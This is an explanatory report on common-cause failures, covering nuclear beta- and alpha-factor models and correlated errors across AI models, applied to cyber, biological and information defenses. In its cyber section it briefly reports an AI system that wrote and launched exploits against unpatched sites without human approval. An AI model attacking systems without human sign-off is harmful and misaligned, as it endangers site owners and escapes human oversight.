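# Common-cause failures across defenses against AI-enabled cyber, biological and information threats

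## What does it mean for several defenses to fail from one cause?

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components from one shared cause within a short time. Nuclear engineers in particular have developed this idea from reliability engineering, because nuclear plants depend on backup pumps, valves and generators that must not all fail together. Societies have a similar problem on a larger scale with their programs against cyberattacks, dangerous pathogens and mass deception, and AI has complicated the work of all three. These separate programs may still depend on the same cloud platform, the same AI model or the same few experts. Anything that two or more defenses need in order to work is a shared dependency, and when it fails, several defenses can fail with it.

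Engineers have not always agreed on what counts as a common-cause failure. *Technical Note: On the definition of common-cause failures*, a paper in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, observed that such failures had occurred in virtually all complex systems that use redundancy, yet no standard definition existed. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines them as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". It also matters that the failures happen within a short time, because if two pumps break from the same design flaw ten years apart, the plant always has a working pump.

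### The three families of defense

Cyber defenses find weaknesses in software, patch them, detect intruders, and respond by isolating infected machines and restoring data from backups. AI helps attackers at several of these points. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, describe a US competition in which one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities organizers had planted in real software. They also wrote, in February 2026, that nobody had reported an AI system conducting a real-world attack from end to end. That is already out of date. In November, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Google's threat researchers found a server on which an AI system compared website software before and after each security fix, worked out what the fix had repaired, wrote an attack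 and launched it at sites that had not yet updated, without a human approving the steps.

Defenders have adopted the same tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 organizations used a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Anthropic, the model's developer, announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would extend the partnership to roughly 150 more organizations. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, lets some customers install patches written by AI agents before its own engineers finish reviewing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) reports that the two companies released an open-source tool that puts AI-generated shields around vulnerable Linux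 software while it runs.

The first defense against biological threats is outbreak surveillance, which tries to detect unusual diseases early. The second is screening by companies that make DNA to order, which can check each requested sequence against known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. The last is medical response, which includes contact tracing, quarantine, vaccines and stockpiled drugs. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. They also cite researchers who used a biological AI model to design a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. It is uncertain how much any of this helps a real attacker, who still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand. The defensive uses are even less certain. AI may speed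 up the detection of outbreaks and the development of drugs and vaccines, but the evidence Bengio and colleagues offer is more about potential than results.

Information defenses detect false or synthetic content, attribute it to its maker, and correct it. They include detection software, watermarks, labels, public notices and media education. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues report, people who talked with an AI system shifted their beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for people who talked with another human. The effect looks much smaller outside the laboratory so far, since only about 1% of the content that social media users or platforms flag as misleading is AI-generated. But the defenses are weak. Detectors of deepfakes (AI-generated images, audio or video of events that never happened) do about 50% worse on real-world examples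 than on test benchmarks, and tracing a fake to its maker is hard when the maker used a model that anyone can download.

The families overlap. An AI-written phishing email deceives a person in order to steal a password, so a deception defense that misses it can also let an intruder into a network. The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes several defenses against such emails. Law enforcement can deter the sender, spam filters and public awareness can stop the email from working, and insurance can compensate the victim. The essay argues more broadly that societies need defenses like these because safeguards inside AI models will not hold everywhere. Users can remove the safeguards cheaply, and the capabilities they restrict also have good uses.

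*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among its goals shifting the balance between attack and defense toward safety, often by developing AI systems that specialize in defensive work. This advice is probably right for each defense taken alone. But if defenders against cyber, biological and information threats all follow it using the same two or three models, their defenses become more capable and also less independent.

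### Independent, cascading and common-cause failures

Several things can break at once for different reasons. Suppose a commuter's bicycle has a flat tire on the same morning that her car will not start because of a worn starter motor. These failures are independent because neither caused the other and nothing caused both.

In a cascading failure, the breakdown of one component overloads the next or deprives it of something it needs. For example, if one of two elevators in an office building stops, everyone crowds into the other, and it stops under the load. Bengio and colleagues give a real example of the second kind. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work, so flights were still delayed.

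In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several defenses directly. A power cut stops two alarm clocks plugged into the same wall socket, and neither clock's failure causes the other's. In a cascade, one failure leads to the next, so someone can step in between them. If one elevator breaks down and its passengers crowd into a second, for example, a guard can keep the second from failing by limiting how many people board. There is no such intermediate step between the power cut and the two clocks, so the remedy has to be in place beforehand.

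Real disasters often combine common-cause and cascading failures. The hurricane was a common cause, since it disrupted roads, railways and airports together, and the continued delays were a cascade. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow to explain why such mixtures are hard to manage. Perrow argued that nobody can foresee all the ways failures will interact in a complex system, and that tight coupling between parts leaves operators little spare time or capacity to notice an error and respond. Jackson expects AI agents to make this worse, because they act fast and are added to systems that are already complex.

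### Redundancy and diversity

Redundancy means having more than one component able to do the same job. Diversity means having components that differ enough not to fail from the same cause. Two plug-in alarm clocks are redundant, so they protect a sleeper if one breaks, but not if the power goes out. Replacing one with a wind-up clock adds diversity, and a power cut then stops only the other. But if she sets both clocks from a phone that shows the wrong time zone, both will still ring at the wrong hour. Engineers call a shared feature that lets one cause reach several components a coupling factor. Components can have many coupling factors, so those that differ in one respect may still fail together because of another.

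Common causes of failure matter for defense in depth, a principle used throughout safety policy. Bengio and colleagues define it as multiple layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails, others remain. But a new layer is not necessarily independent of the existing ones. Bengio and colleagues also note that AI agents may fail in correlated ways if they share a base model or the same tools, although they add that evidence from deployed systems is limited. Organizations that search their code with the same model are a possible example. A kind of flaw that the model tends to miss would stay hidden at every organization that relied on the model alone.

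The nuclear idea of common-cause failure is harder to apply to the whole set of cyber, biological and information defenses. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, works with groups of components that are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A spam filter and a vaccine stockpile have different missions, and neither backs up the other. Strict redundancy exists within a family of defenses, as when a second scanner looks for what the first one missed. When defenses from different families fail together, society loses protection against several threats in the same period, which is a different kind of harm from losing the last backup against one threat. The other similarities on the NRC's list can still apply, since two defenses with different purposes can share a software supplier, a maintenance crew and a power grid.

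### The arithmetic

Unavailability is the probability that a defense does not work when someone needs it. Suppose that three defenses each have an unavailability of 5%, and call each occasion that requires all three a demand. If the defenses fail independently, the probabilities multiply:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000 demands.

Now suppose that the three use one cloud platform, and that in 1 of every 200 demands an outage there disables them all. Keep each defense's total unavailability at 5%, so that 0.5 points come from the outage and 4.5 from the defense's own troubles. On the demands without an outage (99.5% of them), each defense then fails with probability 0.045 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.0452. The chance that all three fail together is

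0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0452³ ≈ 0.0051, or about 1 in 196 demands.

This is roughly 41 times the figure for independent failures. Testing the defenses one at a time would not reveal the difference, since each still works 95% of the time. The shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each defense's failures, a fraction that nuclear engineers call the beta factor.

A shared cause of failure limits how much improving the individual defenses can help. Halving the rate at which each defense fails for its own reasons lowers the chance that all three fail together only from 1 in 196 to about 1 in 200. Adding a fourth defense on the same platform has about the same effect, whereas if all four defenses were independent, the chance would be 1 in 160,000. Halving only the frequency of the outage lowers the chance from 1 in 196 to about 1 in 386.

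A shared cause can have a large effect without disabling every defense. Suppose each of three defenses fails on 2% of demands in ordinary conditions and on 32% in bad conditions, such as when half the staff are ill, and that conditions are bad one time in ten. Each defense then fails on 5% of demands on average. Even if the failures are independent within each set of conditions, all three defenses fail together on about 1 demand in 300, nearly always in bad conditions. These inputs are illustrative. For real defenses, the frequency of the shared cause is usually the hardest number to know.

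### Failing together and being needed together

Defenses can fail together in two ways. They can all stop working, as in the cloud outage above, or they can all work but be needed at once. For example, if a national response team has ten people and a serious incident occupies six, the team can handle any single incident well. Two incidents in the same week require twelve people, so some of the work goes undone even though no one on the team has made a mistake.

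Cyber defenders in late 2026 seem to be in something like the second situation. CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026) cites a count by the security firm Qualys that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times the number in the same month a year earlier. Josh Bressers of the firm VulnCheck put the year's total of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities at 100,000, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. The tools for finding flaws are working very well, but Anthropic says progress is now limited by how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch what AI finds. Once a patch is published, every organization that runs the software has limited time to install it, since an attacker's AI can read the patch too.

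Overload of this sort can lead to failure. One security executive told CNA that emergency patches now go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing, and that the speed and scale of the changes cause failures. Experts and US officials suspected that hurried patching was a major factor in recent disruptions to work, banking and travel, but the causes were still unclear at the time and the link remains unconfirmed. If they are right, a defensive measure was a common cause of these disruptions.

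The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A second cloud supplier helps when the first one goes down, but it does not help an overloaded response team, which needs spare capacity or an agreed order in which to drop tasks. Testing one defense at a time will not reveal this overload, which depends on how often emergencies coincide. Compound crises, in which overlapping emergencies make each other worse, raise that frequency.

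Single points of failure are a familiar worry in AI policy. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, the first edition of the series, gave them a section of their own together with market concentration. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope and no section of that name. For cyber, biological and information defenses taken together, the main candidates are these:

- AI models: if many defensive tools use the same few models, one blind spot can recur in all of them.
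- AI providers and cloud platforms: an outage can stop tools that have different designs and different owners.
- Software suppliers: a faulty update or a compromised package can reach thousands of customers within hours.
- Electric power and telecommunications: laboratories, server rooms and newsrooms all need both, and backup supplies run out.
- Data and warning feeds: analysts who read the same database inherit the same errors and gaps.
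- Agencies, budgets and skilled staff: one budget cut, political shock or wave of resignations can weaken programs that have no technology in common.

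## How do nuclear engineers estimate the chance that backups fail together?

The methods date from the 1970s, when engineers first tried to calculate the probability of a serious reactor accident. Reactors have backups for nearly every safety function. Multiplying the backups' failure probabilities left out shared causes of failure, but engineers had no agreed way to correct for this.

In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama showed how much this could matter. A worker was using a candle to check for air leaks around cables that ran through a wall, and the flame set the foam seal alight. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. Many of them served safety systems that backed each other up, and one reactor lost all of its emergency core cooling systems. The operators kept the core under water with pumps that normally did other jobs.

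Later that year Norman Rasmussen of MIT and his team finished the Reactor Safety Study, the first full estimate of accident risk at US reactors. When they could not measure how much failures depended on each other, they made a rough estimate from two limits. If two pumps each have a 0.01 chance of being unavailable, the chance that both are unavailable is 0.0001 if they fail independently and 0.01 if they always fail together. The team took the geometric mean of these limits, which here is 0.001. The method was convenient because it needs no data on how often pumps fail together, but that also made it hard to trust.

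Backups have continued to fail together since then. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the power grid, and 12 emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site. Only one of the 12 could still supply power, and three reactors melted down. Twelve generators were ample protection against mechanical breakdowns, which tend to affect one machine at a time, but most of them depended on equipment low enough for the tsunami to flood.

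### The beta-factor model

Karl Fleming, an engineer at General Atomic, proposed a simple way to include shared causes in the calculation. He assumed that a certain fraction of a component's failures, called the beta factor (β), disable the whole group of redundant components, and that the rest disable only that component. In *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat date his model to 1974 and trace 19 later versions back to it.

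Write Q for the total unavailability of one pump. A shared cause then disables every pump with probability βQ, and each pump fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)Q. Two pumps both fail if the shared cause occurs or if each fails separately:

P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108. If the pumps were independent it would be 0.0001, so a beta factor of only 10% makes a double failure almost 11 times as likely. For three pumps the last term becomes a cube:

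P(all three fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]³ = 0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.00100

The third pump lowers the chance of losing every pump by only about 7%, much as a fourth defense on a shared cloud platform added almost nothing in the earlier example. However many pumps the plant adds, the chance of losing them all stays above βQ.

Engineers commonly start with a beta factor of 0.1. IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) suggests giving this value to every group of similar components, though it should be too high for most of them, and then studying in detail only the groups that matter to the plant's overall risk. When engineers have no failure records, they can estimate beta from a checklist of defenses. Govardhan Rao and colleagues describe one checklist with 19 items and another with eight, including the separation of components, their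 similarity, the complexity of the system and the training of staff. The methods based on IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic control systems in any industry, use 13 items. All of these methods rely on expert judgment, and the checklists rely on it most.

### Partial failures and the alpha-factor model

In the beta-factor model, a shared cause disables either one component or all of them, but in reality it may disable two generators out of four. Govardhan Rao and colleagues report that the model predicts reliability well for pairs of components but underestimates it for larger groups.

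The Multiple Greek Letter model, from 1983, adds a parameter for each further component. For a group of three it needs two. Here β has a slightly broader meaning, the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables at least one other component. Of those shared failures, γ is the fraction that disable all three. If Q₁ is the probability that one particular pump fails alone, Q₂ the probability that one particular pair fails from a shared cause, and Q₃ the probability that all three do, then:

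Q₁ = (1 − β)Q
Q₂ = ½β(1 − γ)Q
Q₃ = βγQ

The factor of one half is there because each pump belongs to two different pairs.

Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu proposed the alpha-factor model in 1987, according to *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* (O'Connor and Mosleh). Its advantage is that analysts can calculate the parameters directly from failure records. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the alpha factor αₖ as the number of failure events that disabled exactly k components, divided by the total number of failure events in the group. An event that disables three pumps counts once, just as an event that disables one pump does.

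The NRC's modeling guidelines of 1998, which have the report number NUREG/CR-5485, contain a formula that turns these fractions into probabilities. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, reproduces it. For a group of m components that operators test at the same time,

Qₖ = [k ÷ C(m − 1, k − 1)] × (αₖ ÷ αₜ) × Q

Here C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of sets of k components that include a given component, and αₜ is α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ, the average number of components that fail per event.

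Suppose that the records for a group of three pumps show 100 failure events. In 95 of them one pump failed, in 3 two pumps failed, and in 2 all three did. Then α₁ = 0.95, α₂ = 0.03, α₃ = 0.02 and αₜ = 1.07. With Q = 0.01 as before:

Q₁ = (1 ÷ 1) × (0.95 ÷ 1.07) × 0.01 = 0.00888
Q₂ = (2 ÷ 2) × (0.03 ÷ 1.07) × 0.01 = 0.00028
Q₃ = (3 ÷ 1) × (0.02 ÷ 1.07) × 0.01 = 0.00056

As a check, the probabilities of the ways one pump can fail should add up to its total unavailability. The pump can fail alone, with either one of the other two, or with both, and Q₁ + 2Q₂ + Q₃ equals 0.01, as expected.

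All three pumps can fail through one shared cause, through a shared failure of two plus a separate failure of the third, or through three separate failures. The probabilities of these add up to Q₃ + 3Q₁Q₂ + Q₁³, or about 0.00057. The Multiple Greek Letter model gives the same result from these records. Its β is 12/107 because 12 of the 107 individual pump failures had shared causes, and its γ is 6/12 because 6 of those 12 came from events in which all three pumps failed.

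The beta-factor model does not separate partial failures from total ones. An analyst who used it would treat all 12 shared failures as failures of the whole group, and would put the chance of losing all three pumps at 0.00112, about twice the alpha-factor estimate. But the beta-factor model is not always the more cautious one. If the plant needs two working pumps out of three, the failure of any two puts it in trouble. The alpha-factor model puts that risk at about 0.00164 and the beta-factor model at only 0.00136, because the beta-factor model has no category for events that disable exactly two pumps. The IAEA warns that neglecting partial failures leads analysts to underestimate accident frequencies, although usually not by much.

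The IAEA also cites two benchmark exercises, one European and one Scandinavian, in which the choice of model made little difference as long as analysts used consistent data, so most of the difficulty is in the data.

### From failure reports to parameters

Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures for the NRC, whose manual for it is *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007). Analysts search the event reports that plants must send to the regulator, along with two industry collections of equipment failures, for events that meet four conditions. First, two or more components must have failed, been degraded, or been in a state where they would have failed if the plant had needed them. Second, the failures must have come close enough together to put the safety function in doubt. Third, they must have had a single shared cause and coupling mechanism.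 Fourth, the fault must have been inside the components, not in something that supplied them.

For each event, the analysts record a cause, which explains why a component failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the others failed too. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) repeats an example from the NRC manual. Maintenance workers do not properly seal a pump's control cabinet, a steam pipe in the same room later leaks, and the humidity stops the pump. If the same crew had left all the pumps' cabinets unsealed, maintenance would be the coupling factor. The manual sorts coupling factors into five categories: quality, design, maintenance, operation and environment. The database usually lists the most immediate cause, here humidity, because plant reports often do not identify the root cause.

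Many events are ambiguous, so the analysts also write an impact vector, a list of weights for the possibilities that the event amounted to a failure of no components, exactly one, exactly two, and so on. In a 2008 event that Degonish lists from the NRC's data, poor maintenance disabled one diesel generator in a group of five and degraded the other four. The analysts scored each degraded generator at 0.1, which is roughly a one-in-ten chance that it would have failed when needed. The event then counts as 66% of a single failure (0.9⁴), 29% of a double failure (4 × 0.1 × 0.9³), 5% of a triple failure, and less than 1% of anything worse. The weights shrink further if the failures were spread out in time or if the analysts doubt that the cause was shared.

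This event happened in a group of five generators, but most analysts want to know about groups of two or three, so they map the event to the smaller size. In a random pair from the five, both generators would have failed with probability 0.046 and exactly one with probability 0.468. In a 2014 event, a manufacturing error disabled two generators out of three, and a random pair would include both failed machines one time in three. In a 2012 event, both generators of a pair failed. Together, the three events count as 1 + 0.333 + 0.046 = 1.38 double failures, against about 179 single ones, so α₂ for generators that stop while running is 1.38 ÷ 180, or 0.0077.

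An estimate based on three events, two of them partial, is not very secure, so analysts combine it with a prior, an estimate they make from a much broader set of failures before looking at the component itself. The generic prior for groups of two draws on failures of all component types from 1997 to 2015. It has the same weight as 0.47 double failures in 22.9 events, which gives an α₂ of 0.0205. Adding those failures and events to the generator counts raises α₂ from 0.0077 to 0.0091.

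The estimates depend on human judgment at nearly every step. Two analysts review each event, a risk analyst checks the results for consistency, and outside experts do a final review. Analysts can still interpret the same event differently, as Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021) acknowledge in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*. Wishart and colleagues found cases where the database gives one cause in the record of a joint failure and another in the records of its individual failures.

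The test schedule also affects the estimate. When operators test three pumps one at a time, spread over a cycle, each of the three tests could reveal a failure that affects all of them. When they test the pumps together, the whole cycle gives only one such opportunity. The same number of triple failures therefore implies a lower probability if the records come from staggered tests, and the formula for staggered testing is simply

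Qₖ = αₖQ ÷ C(m − 1, k − 1)

In the example with three pumps, using the formula for staggered testing lowers Q₃ from 0.00056 to 0.0002. Failure reports generally do not record which testing schedule applied. With Degonish's figures for diesel generators that fail to start (α₂ = 0.0087 and Q = 0.00222), the chance that both generators of a pair fail is 1.9 in 100,000 by the staggered formula and 3.8 in 100,000 by the non-staggered one. Degonish's results show 1.9 in 100,000 for both, apparently because the calculation dropped the factor k from the non-staggered formula.

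### Current values and the 2026 update

The latest published estimates use failures from 2006 to 2020. For groups of two components, the table gives α₂, the fraction of failure events that disable both. For comparison, it also gives the generic prior, which draws on a longer and older record.

| Component and type of failure | α₂ | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Motor-driven pump fails to start, all causes | 0.0107 | Ma and colleagues |
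| Same, design causes only | 0.0152 | Ma and colleagues |
| Same, human causes only | 0.0194 | Ma and colleagues |
| Same, environmental causes only | 0.0347 | Ma and colleagues |
| Diesel generator fails to start | 0.0087 | Degonish |
| Diesel generator fails to take up its load | 0.0032 | Degonish |
| Diesel generator stops while running | 0.0091 | Degonish |
| All components, generic prior | 0.0205 | Wishart and colleagues |
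| All components, extreme environmental stress only | 0.219 | Wishart and colleagues |

The value for pumps, 0.0107, corresponds to a beta factor of about 0.02 if operators test both pumps together, so the usual starting value of 0.1 is about five times too high for pumps. The value for extreme environmental stress, 0.219, corresponds to a beta factor of about 0.36, so 0.1 is far too low in that case. A failure caused by something external, such as a storm, is much more likely to disable the backup too than a failure caused by a worn bearing.

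Breaking the estimates down by cause is fairly new. The NRC wants cause-specific estimates because it judges how serious a plant's mistakes are. If poor maintenance disables one pump, the NRC wants to know how likely poor maintenance was to disable the other one too, which an average over all causes does not show. But splitting a small number of events into five cause groups leaves even fewer events for each estimate. According to Wishart and colleagues, about a quarter of the cause-specific estimates have an error factor above 20, which means that the upper end of the plausible range is more than 20 times the middle. They recommend dropping these estimates, which seems right, since numbers so uncertain can support almost any conclusion.

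Common-cause failures have also become rarer. Ma and colleagues count 164 at US plants from 1997 to 2001, about 33 a year, and 13 from 2017 to 2020, about 3 a year. Failures that disabled a whole group fell from 5 a year to one every two years. The decline is good for safety, but with fewer observations the estimates depend more on the prior. Ma and colleagues suggest that the estimates may eventually need a new method.

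Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC update the parameters every five years. They planned the next update for 2026, using failures from 2011 to 2025. It will replace the generic prior with separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and everything else. The average values in the new priors for pumps and generators are 40 to 70% below the generic ones, while those for strainers, the screens that keep debris out of cooling water, are two to three times as high. The laboratory also plans to study failures that affect more than one reactor at the same site. The present parameters come from events within single reactors, and engineers believe the coupling between reactors is usually weaker. It was not weaker at Fukushima, where one flood reached the generators of several reactors.

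The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the handbook its staff use to assess incidents, still covers the older beta-factor and Multiple Greek Letter models alongside the alpha factors.

### Shared supports and leftover dependence

Engineers model some kinds of dependence directly instead of using beta or alpha factors. A risk assessment usually includes a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted outcome, such as no cooling water, and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. If two pumps draw power from the same electrical panel, the analyst includes the panel as a separate item in the tree. If the panel has an unavailability of 0.002, the chance of losing both pumps is about 0.002 + 0.00108, or roughly 0.003, and the tree shows that a second panel would help more than a third pump.

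The beta factor accounts for the common-cause failures that remain after the analyst has put every known dependence into the fault tree. These include failures from unnoticed design flaws, unforeseen maintenance errors, and other causes too numerous or obscure to list. The IAEA advises analysts to model specific mechanisms explicitly whenever they can. At the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia, for example, analysts realized that steam could get into all three auxiliary feedwater pumps and stop them from moving water. Two of the pumps ran on electric motors and one on a steam turbine, but steam in the pump itself could disable either type. The analysts added this mechanism to the fault tree as a separate event.

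Explicit modeling can count the same failure twice. If the records behind a pump's unavailability of 0.01 already include days when the electrical panel was down, adding the panel to the tree counts those days again. Analysts therefore need to decide exactly what each component includes. Wishart and colleagues cite a code in the NRC's database for generators that failed because the fuel tank was empty. They argue that the tank should either count as part of the generator or have its own entry in the model. The NRC has also noted that uncertainty about which components to group together may lead analysts to overstate the risk of common-cause failure.

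Wishart and colleagues would also remove extreme environmental events from the alpha factors. An alpha factor is an average over ordinary failures, which can happen at any time. A storm that washes debris into a plant's water intake can clog all the strainers within hours, so the analysis needs estimates of how often such storms come and how likely the strainers are to clog when one does. Fukushima supports this approach. An alpha factor of 0.009 for diesel generators is little help in predicting what happens when seawater covers their electrical equipment, since the chance of losing nearly all of them is then close to 1. Analysts needed a good estimate of how often a tsunami could exceed the plant's defenses.

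Digital control systems raise the same issue. Ma and colleagues distinguish between a fault that disables several redundant channels inside a control system and a fault in the control system that stops pumps and valves elsewhere in the plant. The first is a common-cause failure in the traditional sense. They would include the second explicitly in the fault tree, as engineers do with electric power. A cloud platform that several defenses use would presumably belong there too.

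### Protections against common-cause failure

Most protections remove a coupling factor, and past failures suggest which factors deserve attention. Watson and Edwards (1979) studied joint failures in the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries and found that design and maintenance errors were the main causes.

Diversity protects mainly against design errors. A plant can pair a pump that runs on an electric motor with one that runs on a steam turbine, or buy equipment from two manufacturers. The IAEA says analysts usually treat fully diverse components as immune to common-cause failure, but it warns them to check for identical parts inside. They should also check what the components connect to. At Fukushima, some generators were cooled by seawater and others by air. Two of the air-cooled generators stood in a separate building and stayed dry, but they could not power the reactors because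 the water had flooded the switchgear that carried their electricity.

Physical separation protects against fires, floods and other local hazards. After the Browns Ferry fire, the NRC issued a rule in 1980 requiring older plants to keep one set of shutdown equipment safe from any single fire. One way to comply is to separate redundant cables with a barrier that can withstand fire for three hours. Another is to keep them at least 20 feet apart with nothing flammable between them, and to install fire detectors and automatic sprinklers. This kind of separation does little against a flood, where a difference in height matters more than distance.

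Staggered testing shortens the time a shared fault can stay hidden. Suppose operators test each of two pumps once a month, and a fault affecting both develops on a random day. If they test both pumps on the same day, the fault stays hidden for half a month on average. If they test the pumps two weeks apart, it stays hidden for about a week. Krcal and Bäckström (2014), in *Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum*, calculate that staggering can lower the average probability of a shared failure of k components by up to a factor of k. This works only if operators promptly check the other components when one fails its test. For diesel generators, US rules allow 24 hours. Krcal and Bäckström add that analysts can easily count the benefit twice by starting with an estimate that already assumes staggered tests and then staggering the tests again in their model.

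Staggered maintenance reduces the risk of repeating a human error. A crew that services both generators on the same afternoon can make the same mistake on each. Servicing them on different days, preferably with different crews, leaves time for a test to expose the mistake before anyone repeats it. But both crews usually follow the same written instructions. In the one case in the 2006–2020 data in which both generators of a pair failed to start, the cause was an inadequate procedure, which a second crew would probably have followed too.

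## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Cyber, biological and information defenders who rely on similar AI models could share a blind spot for a long time without noticing it. They would soon learn of an outage, but a tool with a blind spot keeps running and raises no alarm. Buying models from several developers reduces this risk only if the models make different mistakes. Forty years ago, software engineers tested a similar assumption about human programmers and found that it did not hold.

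### Programs that fail together

N-version programming is a way to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and taking the majority's answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same NASA specification, without talking to each other. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

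Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, reported that separately written versions of the same program were extremely reliable individually, but that two or more of them failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the result. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed their work.

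The usual explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to a pair of AI models, one of which writes code while the other checks it. Let b(x) be the chance that the first model makes a certain kind of flaw in situation x, and t(x) the chance that the second model misses it. Averaged over all situations, the chance that a flaw gets past both is

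P(escape) = (average of b) × (average of t) + Cov(b, t)

The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when situations that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Suppose two models have the error rates of the defenses in the first section's example, 2% on ordinary questions and 32% on the 10% that are hard. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of questions, but the real figure is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.32², or about 1.06%.

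Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems and asked for a version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those programs never failed on the million random inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

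Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake in geometry. Two of the specification's 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. These programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs. OpenAI's Codex was the only system whose admitted programs all ran without a failure.

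Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They call this the strongest evidence so far that the technique is useful with coding agents. But much of the improvement comes from outvoting one very bad program, which accounts for 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. The remaining totals fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. If that is right, voting without the bad program lowers the average only from about 173 failures to about 136. A vote removes a mistake only when a minority of the group shares it, and almost a third of the possible groups include at least two of those 18 programs.

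The experiment used a single specification, so the numbers could differ a lot for other software. But a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), points the same way. It compares the reliability gained by voting among programs with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. According to Ghanem, the study covered 224 problems and twelve models, and votes among five programs delivered less than half of the expected gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming language or prompt.

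### Shared wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both got wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Most questions on that leaderboard have more options than those on HELM.

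Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these similarities. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

But random choice may be too low a baseline. Some wrong answers look right, so two models could choose the same one without having much else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this. For each pair among 38 models, it uses the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question draws models toward the same wrong answer. A pair scores 0 if the two models share only as many errors as this estimate predicts, and 1 if they share as many as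 possible.

Tieman and Markou also wanted to predict which pairs of models would share errors. They had each model write 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then used a compression program to measure how many patterns two models' texts shared, because texts with more patterns in common take up less space when compressed together. They subtracted the similarity that comes only from how often each character appears. On ten separate benchmarks, the score for shared errors fell from 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text to 0.086 for the least similar.

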